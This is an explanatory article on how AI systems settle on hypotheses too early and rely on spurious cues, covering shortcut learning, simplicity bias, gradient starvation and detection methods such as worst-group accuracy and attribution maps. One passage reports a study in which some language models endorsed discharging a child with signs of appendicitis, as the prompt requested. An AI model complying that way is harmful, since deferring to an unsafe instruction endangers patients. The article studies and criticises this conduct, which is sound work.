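# Premature pattern-fitting in AI systems: early hypotheses, spurious cues and how they are detected

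## What makes an early hypothesis premature

An AI system fits a pattern prematurely when it settles on a rule, cause or reading of a task before there is enough evidence to choose it over the alternatives. An image classifier trained to recognise skin cancer may instead learn to detect the ink that doctors draw around suspicious moles. A chatbot told "my son has a stomach ache" may assume a stomach bug and give dietary advice without asking where it hurts. Machine-learning researchers, psychologists and physicians have studied failures like these, mostly under different names. Calling a hypothesis premature implies that it was a mistake to settle on it so soon, but settling early is often the right thing to do.

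The root problem is what philosophers call underdetermination, which means that the available evidence may be too thin to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping bill. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. They can't have bought six oranges, but four different combinations with some of each fruit cost exactly $10, and the total gives no reason to prefer one. Correlations have the same problem. If children who play violent video games are rougher in the playground, the games may be making them rough, rough children may seek out such games, or bullying may cause both. The correlation would be expected under all three explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the others.

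In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued, in his "new riddle of induction", that past observations fit the generalisations people usually draw no better than they fit very different ones, which make very different predictions. A learner with no preferences among rules could therefore never generalise beyond its data. It has to favour some rules before the observations decide between them, and doing so is not in itself a defect. Waiting for more evidence can help when a question is open only because the current evidence is thin, but there may be questions that no possible evidence could settle. An answer can be called premature only if more evidence could have settled the question.

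Machine learning has its own version of the problem. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means showing it examples with known answers, scoring its errors with a quantity called the loss, and adjusting the weights to bring the loss down. Developers then check the network on held-out examples, which come from the same source but played no part in the training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the expected loss of a predictor $f$ on the training source $P$ as

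$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

where $X$ is an input, $Y$ its right answer and $\ell$ the loss on a single case. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors for which $R_P$ is about equally low. The held-out check cannot tell such predictors apart, and yet they may behave very differently in use. To show this, D'Amour and colleagues retrained image, medical and language models while varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Models with matching held-out scores came apart on tests that probed some particular behaviour. Which rule a network picks up can hang on something close to a coin toss.

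### Bayes' rule and the two urns

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift a learner between hypotheses. The probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

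Here $P(H)$ is the prior probability, $P(H\mid E)$ is the posterior, and $P(E)$ is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses being considered. The rule is a standard for reasoning, and *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2016) starts from the fact that people often fall short of it.

Psychologists have a task that keeps the arithmetic easy. One urn holds 85 orange beads and 15 black ones, the other 15 orange and 85 black. The experimenter picks an urn out of sight and draws beads one at a time, putting each back, until the participant is ready to name the urn. Suppose that both urns are equally likely at the start and that the first two beads are orange. The probability of the mostly orange urn is then

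$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}=\frac{0.7225}{0.745}\approx 0.97$$

With urns of 60:40 and 40:60 the same two beads give $0.36/0.52\approx 0.69$.

*Autistic traits influence the strategic diversity of information sampling* sets out a model in which an ideal observer names the urn whose main colour matches the majority of the draws. After two orange beads, a third bead cannot change the choice, because orange would still be ahead even if that bead were black. This is true for both the 85:15 and the 60:40 urns. The earliest possible reversal requires the next three beads to be black, which has a probability of about 2% with the 85:15 urns and 11% with the 60:40 urns.

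The figures of 0.97 and 0.69 do not by themselves show whether stopping at two is premature, because that also depends on how bad a wrong guess is compared with drawing more beads. At 85:15, continuing until one colour leads by three takes about 1.6 more beads on average and cuts the chance of a wrong guess from 3% to 0.5%. At 60:40, it takes about 4.3 more beads and cuts the chance from 31% to 23%. The extra draws are worthwhile in both tasks if a wrong guess is as bad as having to draw 100 beads, but in neither if it is only as bad as drawing 50. The observer is much less sure after two beads at 60:40, but each further bead also adds less certainty.

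Averbeck (2015), in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, calculated the best stopping point for a task of this type with a limited supply of beads. For the same sequence of draws, the best time to decide moved from the eleventh bead to the second when he raised the deduction per bead from 0.005 to 0.025 units of reward. With no deduction, it is always best to draw every bead. Burk and Averbeck (2023), in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, simulated patient players and impulsive ones, who put less weight on future rewards. When the beads were less informative than the players expected, the impulsive player earned more because it lost less reward on draws that were hardly worth making.

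Whether an early hypothesis is premature depends not only on timing but also on the strength of the evidence and the harm that waiting or a mistake would do. Counting beads measures only the timing, yet psychologists score people this way. *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* defines an extreme jump to conclusions as deciding after two beads or fewer, and *A replication study of JTC bias, genetic liability for psychosis* defines jumping to conclusions as deciding after a single bead. A commitment can also become premature after it is made, which the urn task doesn't test because it ends with the guess. Someone who names the orange urn at a probability of 0.97 has done nothing wrong, but if ten black beads then come up and the person won't reconsider, the commitment has become premature.

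### What it means for a model to hold a hypothesis

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It answers a question by adding one piece at a time to a starting text, called the prompt. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reasoning models are trained to do this at length. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It writes a step, takes an action such as a search, receives the result and continues.

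Saying that any of these systems has a hypothesis means only that its answers, over a well-chosen set of tests, match those it would give if it were applying that rule. It implies nothing about belief or understanding. For example, the horse Clever Hans tapped out answers to sums with his hoof for German crowds in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied who asked the questions, whether the questioner knew the answer, and whether Hans could see him. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Pfungst concluded that the horse stopped tapping when he saw the questioner's tension ease. That rule is a hypothesis in this limited sense, and Pfungst found it without settling what went on in the horse's mind.

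Researchers can also examine a neural network's internal computations. At each point in a text, a language model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from these states, such as whether an answer will be right. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required looking things up, and compared its hidden states across the runs at the fourth step. When the states were more alike, the runs also varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35), though much of this came from runs that had retrieved the same documents. The similarity of the states did not show whether the agent had settled on a right or wrong answer. It averaged 0.903 on questions that the agent mostly got right and 0.932 on questions where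 it mostly repeated one wrong answer, a difference that could easily be chance. Probes for correctness did about as well as guessing. Mehta and Datta therefore reserve "premature" for early settling that prevents a useful revision, and they concede that their experiments did not directly observe an agent rejecting a correction.

### Five places where the failure can occur

Imagine a child with abdominal pain. The true cause is appendicitis, and the tempting early hypothesis is a stomach infection.

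The error may originate in training, before the child arrives. Suppose a hospital trains a network on old records to flag appendicitis, and nearly every child in those records who had appendicitis also had a surgeon's note on file. A network that relies on the note will score well on the hospital's own held-out records but fail in an emergency room where it gets the file before any surgeon does. Such a rule is a shortcut, and it rests on a spurious correlation, a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data and fails elsewhere. The ink around the moles is a real example. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the ink recorded the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information that is not in the picture, so the best possible predictor on the training images would have to use the ink. Fixing the network would have required a different kind of data rather than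 more images from the same clinics.

Suppose a parent types one line about a child's stomach ache, and a language model replies that it is probably an infection and that plain rice will help. The model should not have answered before asking where the pain was and whether the child had a fever. Physicians call this premature closure. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, apply the term to language models and define it as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", meaning that the model gives an answer or advice when a question, an abstention, a referral or a refusal would have been safer. A model can do this without favouring any single diagnosis, as one of their cases shows. A patient mentioned recurring hand tremors and little else, and the model Grok 3 produced a detailed list of possible causes with interim advice before it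 recommended follow-up care.

A model can also reach the wrong answer when it has all the information it needs. A reasoning model might have the child's full notes, with everything a surgeon would want to know, yet write in the third line of its chain of thought that this looks like an infection and spend the next forty lines building on that diagnosis. To detect a commitment made during reasoning, researchers can use an early exit, which means cutting the chain of thought short and making the model answer at once. If the answer at line three is already the final answer, the model committed early. This test doesn't show whether the remaining evidence should have changed the answer.

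An agent that can order investigations may choose the wrong tests. If it guesses that a child has an infection, it may ask what the child ate and whether a sister is also ill, and send off a stool sample, but never order the ultrasound scan that could tell the two diagnoses apart. The classic laboratory version is Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Choosing evidence and drawing conclusions from it are separable skills, and *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) scores them separately. Sampling loss is what a player loses by gathering poor evidence, even if an ideal reasoner then picked the likeliest hypothesis. Inference loss is what the player loses by drawing poor conclusions from the evidence it gathered. Longer reasoning reduced the models' inference loss more than their sampling loss, so an agent that reasons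 for longer could still fail to order the scan.

Finally, the scan is done and shows a swollen appendix. The agent notes this as an incidental finding and goes on treating an infection. This is a failure to revise, though holding on to a hypothesis against contrary evidence is not always a mistake. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and doubted the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed, they again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Both guesses were reasonable because astronomers could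 check them with a telescope. The agent could likewise suspect that someone had mixed up the scans, as long as it then asked for another one.

### Overfitting, hallucination and sycophancy

Three better-known faults are easy to mistake for these. An overfitted model has learned accidental details of its training examples, so it scores worse on held-out examples from the same source. The appendicitis network did well on the old hospital's held-out records, because those also contained the surgeon's note, so its failure at a new hospital is not overfitting. Collecting more of the same records, a standard remedy for overfitting, would not change this network.

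A model hallucinates when it presents something it has made up as fact. If its summary of the child's case includes a normal white-cell count when nobody took any blood, that is a hallucination, even if the count supports a hasty diagnosis of infection. The diagnosis could also be hasty if all the findings behind it were true. Checking the summary line by line against the record would therefore expose the invented count, but it wouldn't show that the model had settled on a diagnosis too early.

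Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what the user seems to want, is the hardest of the three to separate out. Handler and colleagues describe a query about a five-year-old with three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen, fever, nausea and examination signs that point strongly to appendicitis. The query told the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics and a follow-up in the morning. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan, sometimes naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis while still documenting the discharge. Handler and colleagues count this as premature closure, which fits their definition because the safe response was to stop and escalate. But in the responses that named appendicitis, the hypothesis was correct. The model followed the instruction anyway, and prompting it to consider more diagnoses would probably not have helped.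 A fair test would be to delete the instruction and see whether the model then sends the child to a surgeon, which would show that the fault was compliance.

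## How trained models come to rely on spurious cues

Clever Hans had passed an official inspection before Pfungst tested him. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a veterinarian, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, concluded that there was no trickery. The commission was right, because the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, did not know he was giving the answers away. Testing Hans on more sums under the usual conditions would only have produced more right answers. Pfungst found the rule the horse was using by changing the conditions so that the cue no longer accompanied the sum.

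A shortcut in a neural network has the same structure. Let $P$ be the source of the training data, as before, and $Q$ the conditions in which people go on to use the network. Let $C$ be a cue, meaning some property of the input such as its colour, and $Y$ the right answer. The cue predicts the answer in training, but the relation later changes:

$$P(Y\mid C)\neq Q(Y\mid C)$$

A shortcut $f$ built on such a cue has a low expected loss $R_P(f)$ but a high $R_Q(f)$. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many failures under this name and contrasted shortcuts with the intended rule, which does well under both conditions. In one case, a network detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that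 with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

Sorting coloured handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9) illustrates the definition. Experimenters mislabel a quarter of the images, so no rule based on shape can be expected to score above 75%. They also colour each digit red or green, so that the colour matches the label in 90% of one batch of training images and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a network on these images in the ordinary way for *Gradient Starvation*. It scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, where guessing would have scored 50%. A network that used greyscale copies scored 73.0% in the test. Colour predicted the labels better than shape did on the training images, so minimising training loss alone favoured relying on colour.

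### Early evidence from language tasks

Much of the early evidence came from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open. To build the large datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a first sentence and asked them to write one second sentence of each type. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers often made a sentence false with a word like "nobody" or "never", and left one open by adding a reason, such as "to catch a stick". The instructions for one dataset, SNLI, may have encouraged the second habit, since their worked example included the phrase "to catch a stick".

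Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence, which should not have been enough to find the answer. It still picked the right answer for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of a later dataset, MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common answer. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the SNLI questions that this classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. The gap suggests that the models used the same cues, though the questions without them may also have been harder.

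*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models use particular rules to decide if one sentence implies another. One rule was that the second sentence must be true if all its words appear in the first. This rule works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but fails if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the paper's test set, HANS, such rules give the right answer half the time. Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right on that half, but mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where chance was 50%. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 0% when the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom.

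The training data did little to discourage the models from relying on the word-overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in MultiNLI that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not, so a model could have handled them by learning a second crude rule, about negation, and keeping the first.

Larger models do better on HANS. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) reports scores of 73.8% for a large version of BERT and 78.9% for T5-3B, which has three billion parameters. A model that always applied the overlap rule would score 50%, so these models relied on the rule much less, though they still used it to some extent.

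### Simple features come first

Training data often contain both the spurious cue and the intended feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to test which one a network would use. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. One piece is enough when one class has negative values and the other positive, while classes that alternate in five bands need four.

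In one experiment, researchers made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. A 0 always appeared above a car and a 1 above a truck, so either half of the image was enough to tell the two classes apart. Four standard image networks learned the task perfectly. Shuffling the photographs among the test images did not change their accuracy, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. The photographs were also learnable, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to sort cars from trucks without the digits.

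Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive. In another dataset, the simple feature could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each of several complex features could predict it perfectly. Networks of six sizes scored 94% to 95% on held-out examples, and fell to chance when Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple feature. An extensive search over learning rates and other training settings did not help. When the researchers removed the simple feature and kept the same number of examples, the networks reached 100%. Relying on the simple feature therefore lowered accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data, which shortcuts do not always do.

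Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute the use of these artificial datasets to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far smaller than those used in practice. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely. Real photographs seldom contain both a simple cue and a complex cue that each predict the label perfectly, so networks trained on them may well rely on a mix of simple and complex cues.

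### Why the harder feature stays unlearned

Learning the simple feature first would do little harm if the network then went on to learn the other. The usual loss function makes this slow. Take a problem with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a network with output $f(x)$. The margin $m=y\,f(x)$ is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss, and the rate at which it falls as the margin grows, are

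$$\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad -\frac{d\ell}{dm}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

An example's weight in the next adjustment of the network falls from 0.5 at margin 0 to 0.018 at margin 4, a factor of about 28. Once an easy cue has brought an example to margin 4, that example hardly affects what the network learns about anything else.

Suppose that every training example has an easy feature of size 3 and a hard feature of size 1, both of which always point to the right label. The output is a weighted sum of the two:

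$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2,\qquad x_1=3y,\quad x_2=y$$

If both weights start at zero, each step changes $w_1$ three times as much as $w_2$. By the time the margin reaches 4, the easy feature contributes 3.6 and the hard one 0.4. The hard feature would have contributed all 4 on its own. If the easy feature points the wrong way in use, the margin becomes $0.4-3.6=-3.2$, and the model is about 96% confident in the wrong answer. Longer training would not fix this. The hard feature would contribute 4 only when the total margin reached 40, with the easy feature contributing the other 36. At that margin, an example's weight is about $4\times10^{-18}$.

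*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features starve rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues gave it a formal definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to another. The first starves the second if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0$$

so that making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second. They proved that this happens in very wide networks, whose training is almost linear, with two classes and two features that partly overlap in the examples. They also saw it in an ordinary small network that had to separate two curved clusters of points. The network drew a curved boundary between them. When the experimenters moved the clusters slightly, so that a straight line could just fit between them, it drew a nearly straight line that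 passed very close to the points. Longer training and standard remedies for overfitting did not bring the curve back.

The same paper tested a remedy, a penalty on large outputs, which limits the model's response to the strong feature and lets its response to the weak one grow. The task was to tell blond from dark hair in about 162,000 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on blond men. With a version of the penalty tuned for each class, accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2%, while overall accuracy fell by three percentage points. The photographs evidently contained enough information to classify blond men much more accurately than ordinary training did.

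Gradient starvation can also be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that neglecting weaker features may protect a network from overfitting if the easy feature still works in deployment.

### When the first data leave a lasting mark

In these experiments the network could go back to every example many times, and it settled early on whatever was easiest to learn. A network can also settle on patterns in the examples it is trained on first. Achille, Rovere and Soatto showed this in their work on critical learning periods, biology's term for the stretch of early life when an animal needs normal sight to develop normal vision. They trained image networks on blurred photographs and later switched to sharp ones. If the switch came too late, the networks never caught up, however long they then trained on sharp images. Starting with upside-down photographs did no lasting harm, probably because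 blurring removes the fine detail that a network's early layers need in order to develop, while turning a picture upside down does not.

Nikishin and colleagues found a similar effect, which they called primacy bias, in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In one experiment in their 2022 paper, they let an agent collect 100 steps of experience and updated its network 100,000 times on those steps before resuming normal training, and the agent never recovered. In another, they gave the data that a struggling agent had collected to a fresh network. The fresh network learned well, so the data were good enough but the first network could no longer learn from them. Periodically resetting part of the network largely fixed the problem.

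Some networks lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the two-thousandth, about the same as a linear model's. This decline is more general than premature commitment, because the network is not stuck on any particular rule. The agent that could not get past its first 100 steps is a better example of premature commitment, because its early training prevented a revision that the later data justified.

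### Sentence templates as cues

Language models can learn to associate the grammatical form of a request with its subject. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If questions about geography usually take this form in training, a model may learn to treat the form as a sign of geography. Shaib and colleagues call a template $t$ spuriously predictive of a domain $d$, such as geography, when the template is much more common in that domain than in the data as a whole, or $P(t\mid d) \gg P(t)$. They give the example of a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the form of a geography question but no meaning.

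To control the link, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own template. For a place and its country, the model might be told that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" and have to supply "France". The wording was deliberately vague so that the model could not infer the subject area from it.

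They trained three sizes of an open model, OLMo-2, on this set and then tested five wordings: the exact training wording, versions with words replaced by synonyms, antonyms, or random words of the same part of speech, and paraphrases with a different structure. They tested each pair of names both with its own template and with one from another domain. The table gives the share of right answers for the versions of OLMo-2 that had already been instruction-tuned, with the result for the pair's own template first and the borrowed one second.

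| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Borrowing a template roughly halved the accuracy that models reached with the exact wording, and neither model size nor instruction training prevented the drop. The errors often fitted the borrowed template. For example, with a template for what kind of thing something is, a model completed the prompt about Catalonia with "province" instead of "Spain". The antonym scores suggest that the form of a sentence can outweigh its meaning, but some of the antonym prompts had not really changed their meaning. In one, a place was said to "lack a superficial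 detachment" from its country, which is close to saying that the two are connected.

When random words filled the template, models gave the right answer at most 27% of the time, so the sequence of parts of speech was not enough by itself. The wording was also vague, which left the template as the only guide, apart from the name, to which fact the model should give. A model that answered "province" for Catalonia was applying the only convention in its training data. The experiment shows that models will learn such a link when the data contain it, but not how often the link causes mistakes with ordinary prompts.

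Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested models as their developers had released them, using templates from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data. For each input, they counted a template as within the domain if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as outside it if the model failed. They then changed the wording. When they used synonyms in a task that involved judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 within the domain and 0.48 outside it. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and GPT-4o-mini scored 1.00 and 0.44. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both. Its scores on a language-inference task were also close, at 0.84 and 0.81, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorised answers rather than reliance on templates.

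This method makes some drop likely whatever the cause. A model that finds certain wordings harder for any reason will fail with them at first and probably fail again when a few words change. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that their results for the GPT and Llama models are speculative, because they could confirm only for OLMo-2 that the developers had used FlanV2 in training. They did not test reasoning models, which might work out what a prompt means before answering it.

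### Whether the data or the learner is at fault

Some shortcuts have no counterexamples in training. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and could only guess when the shapes appeared elsewhere. The intended rule, based on shape, would have fitted the training pictures no better than position did. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller.

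The network had no evidence against its choice, so it would be odd to call that choice premature in the sense of ignoring evidence. A single picture of a star in the wrong corner could have settled the question, but the network had no way to obtain one. The people who made the pictures could have made one, so it would have been premature for them to conclude from the held-out score that the network recognised shapes.

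There is a stronger case for blaming the network when the training data contain counterexamples, such as the 261 sentence pairs in MultiNLI or the 1,387 blond men. Researchers who blame the data say there were too few counterexamples. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the fault lies in the mix of examples, and that the habits of crowd workers did not make any single example wrong. Deleting suspicious examples may not fix the mix, because if every false sentence containing "no" were removed, the word would become a sign that a sentence was true or undetermined. They suggest balancing such words across the answers instead. McCoy and colleagues found that adding examples like those in HANS to the training set made the failures less severe.

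Others attribute the problem to the learner. Pezeshki and colleagues give the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and it will typically learn to follow the arrows because that is simpler, even though the book still contains the information about how to play. They see nothing wrong with learning to follow the arrows, as long as the network also learns chess.

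If every example fits the shortcut, as with the surgeon's notes, more data of the same kind should not help under either view. The two views differ when some examples contradict the shortcut. Suppose MultiNLI were ten times larger and had 2,610 counterexamples to the overlap rule. If the problem was too little evidence, the network should now begin to abandon the rule. If the problem was a bias toward simple features, the network should keep using the rule, because the proportion of counterexamples is unchanged and they influence the average training step no more than before.

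Shah and colleagues' results support the second prediction. Their networks had enough examples to learn the complex features perfectly but still relied on a simple one that was right 95% of the time. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group of examples is more complex for the model than another. Changing the model or how it is trained can also help, without new data. Of the models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MultiNLI, one that was given each sentence's grammatical structure did better on some parts of HANS than two that were not. The penalty on large outputs doubled accuracy on blond men when training on the same photographs.

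More training sometimes helps, but not always. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents on small puzzles that required keeping track of a hidden state to earn a reward. With one training method, five times as much training raised the score on a puzzle about divisibility by three from 51% to 95% of the best possible. The same increase left the score at 67%, no better than random play, on a puzzle about whether a count was odd or even. A different method reached about 80% on that puzzle with the usual amount of training. These agents had mostly failed to learn the task rather than learned a shortcut.

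The coloured digits are the hardest case to blame on the learner, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. The penalty on large outputs raised the test score from 23.7% to 68.4%, but the network still learned the colours. On blank coloured images, where colour was the only cue and usually indicated the wrong label, it scored 9.4%, the same as a network trained without the penalty. The penalised network had also learned the shapes, and its predictions from colour were less confident. Pezeshki and colleagues had to use the test images to choose the penalty's strength, because nothing in the training images indicated that colour was the unreliable cue.

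## How reliance on spurious cues is detected

A shortcut can go unnoticed because its cue still works on most held-out examples. Suppose that 95% of the birds in a set of photographs appear on their usual background, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and that a network looks only at the background. It gets all of those birds right and all the others wrong, so its average accuracy is

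$$0.95\times 1+0.05\times 0=0.95$$

A network that recognised birds by their shape, and made mistakes on 5% of pictures of every kind, would have the same average. Worst-group accuracy tells the two networks apart. Researchers sort the test cases into groups by right answer and cue, and report the accuracy for the group in which the network does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f)=\min_{g}\,P\big(f(X)=Y\mid G=g\big)$$

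where $G$ is the group that a case belongs to. Here there are four groups, because each kind of bird can appear on either background. The network that looks at the background scores 0% on waterbirds on land, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The network that looks at shape scores about 95% in every group.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) turned this example into a dataset called Waterbirds. Its training and test images contain the four groups in different proportions, as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes. Average accuracy depends heavily on these proportions. If half the test birds were on the unusual background, the background network's average would fall to 50%, while its worst-group accuracy would stay at 0%. Researchers also have to test on held-out cases, because large networks can fit even the rare groups perfectly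 in training and then fail on new examples from them, as *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* reports.

The gap can be large on real data too. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT to flag toxic online comments. It averaged 92.6% but scored only 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups. Each group combined a label, toxic or non-toxic, with one of eight identities that a comment might mention, such as Muslim or Black.

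To compute worst-group accuracy, someone must first think of the cue and label the test cases for it. A network that relied on a photographer's watermark might do well in all four groups of Waterbirds. Each group's accuracy is also an average, which can conceal differences among the group's members. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most training methods lost worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the rare groups changed. One method that had done very well on the original data dropped by about 35% after such a change.

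### Tests for a suspected cue

To run a partial-input baseline, researchers only need to know which part of the input a proper solution would require. They remove that part, train a classifier on the rest, and check whether it beats chance. Gururangan and colleagues hid the first sentence of each pair. If the classifier beats chance, the data contain cues to the answer, but a model given the whole input may not rely on them. If the classifier scores at chance, there may still be cues in the relation between the parts. For example, a classifier that sees only one sentence cannot detect that the two sentences share many words.

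Researchers who suspect a particular cue can collect cases where it points to the wrong answer, as in the HANS test set. A model that is almost always right when the word-overlap rule works, and almost always wrong when it fails, must be using that rule or one that gives nearly the same answers. A score of 50% on the cases where the rule fails would be harder to interpret, because the model might be using the rule sometimes or might just find those sentences difficult. A high score on those cases shows only that the model isn't relying on the cue the test was built around.

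Researchers can avoid comparing easy cases with hard ones by editing a single case. In a counterfactual edit, they change the cue, keep the right answer the same, and measure how far the prediction moves. If $x$ is the original, $x'$ the edited version without the cue, and $y$ the answer that the cue usually goes with, the effect is

$$\Delta p = p(y\mid x')-p(y\mid x)$$

A clearly negative average over many edits shows that something the edits changed had been supporting the answer. Ideally, the edits change only the cue. But suppose the first sentence is "A man is playing guitar on stage" and the second is "Nobody is playing". Changing the second sentence to "The stage is empty" removes the negation and keeps the contradiction, but it also removes the shared word "playing", so a change in the prediction could be due to either removal.

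### What attribution maps miss

An attribution map shades each part of an input according to how much it contributed to the network's output. People seem able to use one without suspecting a spurious cue beforehand, since they can see when the shading is in the wrong place. In 2016, one such map showed that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps would reveal a cue to someone who wasn't looking for it. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave every image of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes.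 They counted the network as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the class paired with the cue, and as normal if each cue switched fewer than 10%.

They then compared four kinds of map with an ideal map that marked only the cue, using a similarity score on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. For bone-age networks that relied on the tag, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 on images with the tag. A tester who already suspected a visible cue could therefore use the maps to confirm it, but the maps were unreliable for the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

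The maps also often highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. On dog photographs, the simplest kind of map scored 0.76 for a network that ignored the tag and 0.71 for one that relied on it, so a map centred on the tag was not evidence that the network relied on it.

On images without the tag, the maps had no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these maps would not alert anyone to an unknown cue. The results are less clear-cut, because three of the four kinds of map looked fairly different for reliant and normal bone-age networks, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But a practitioner could only notice this difference by comparing against a normal network, and someone who already had a normal network would have little need for the map.

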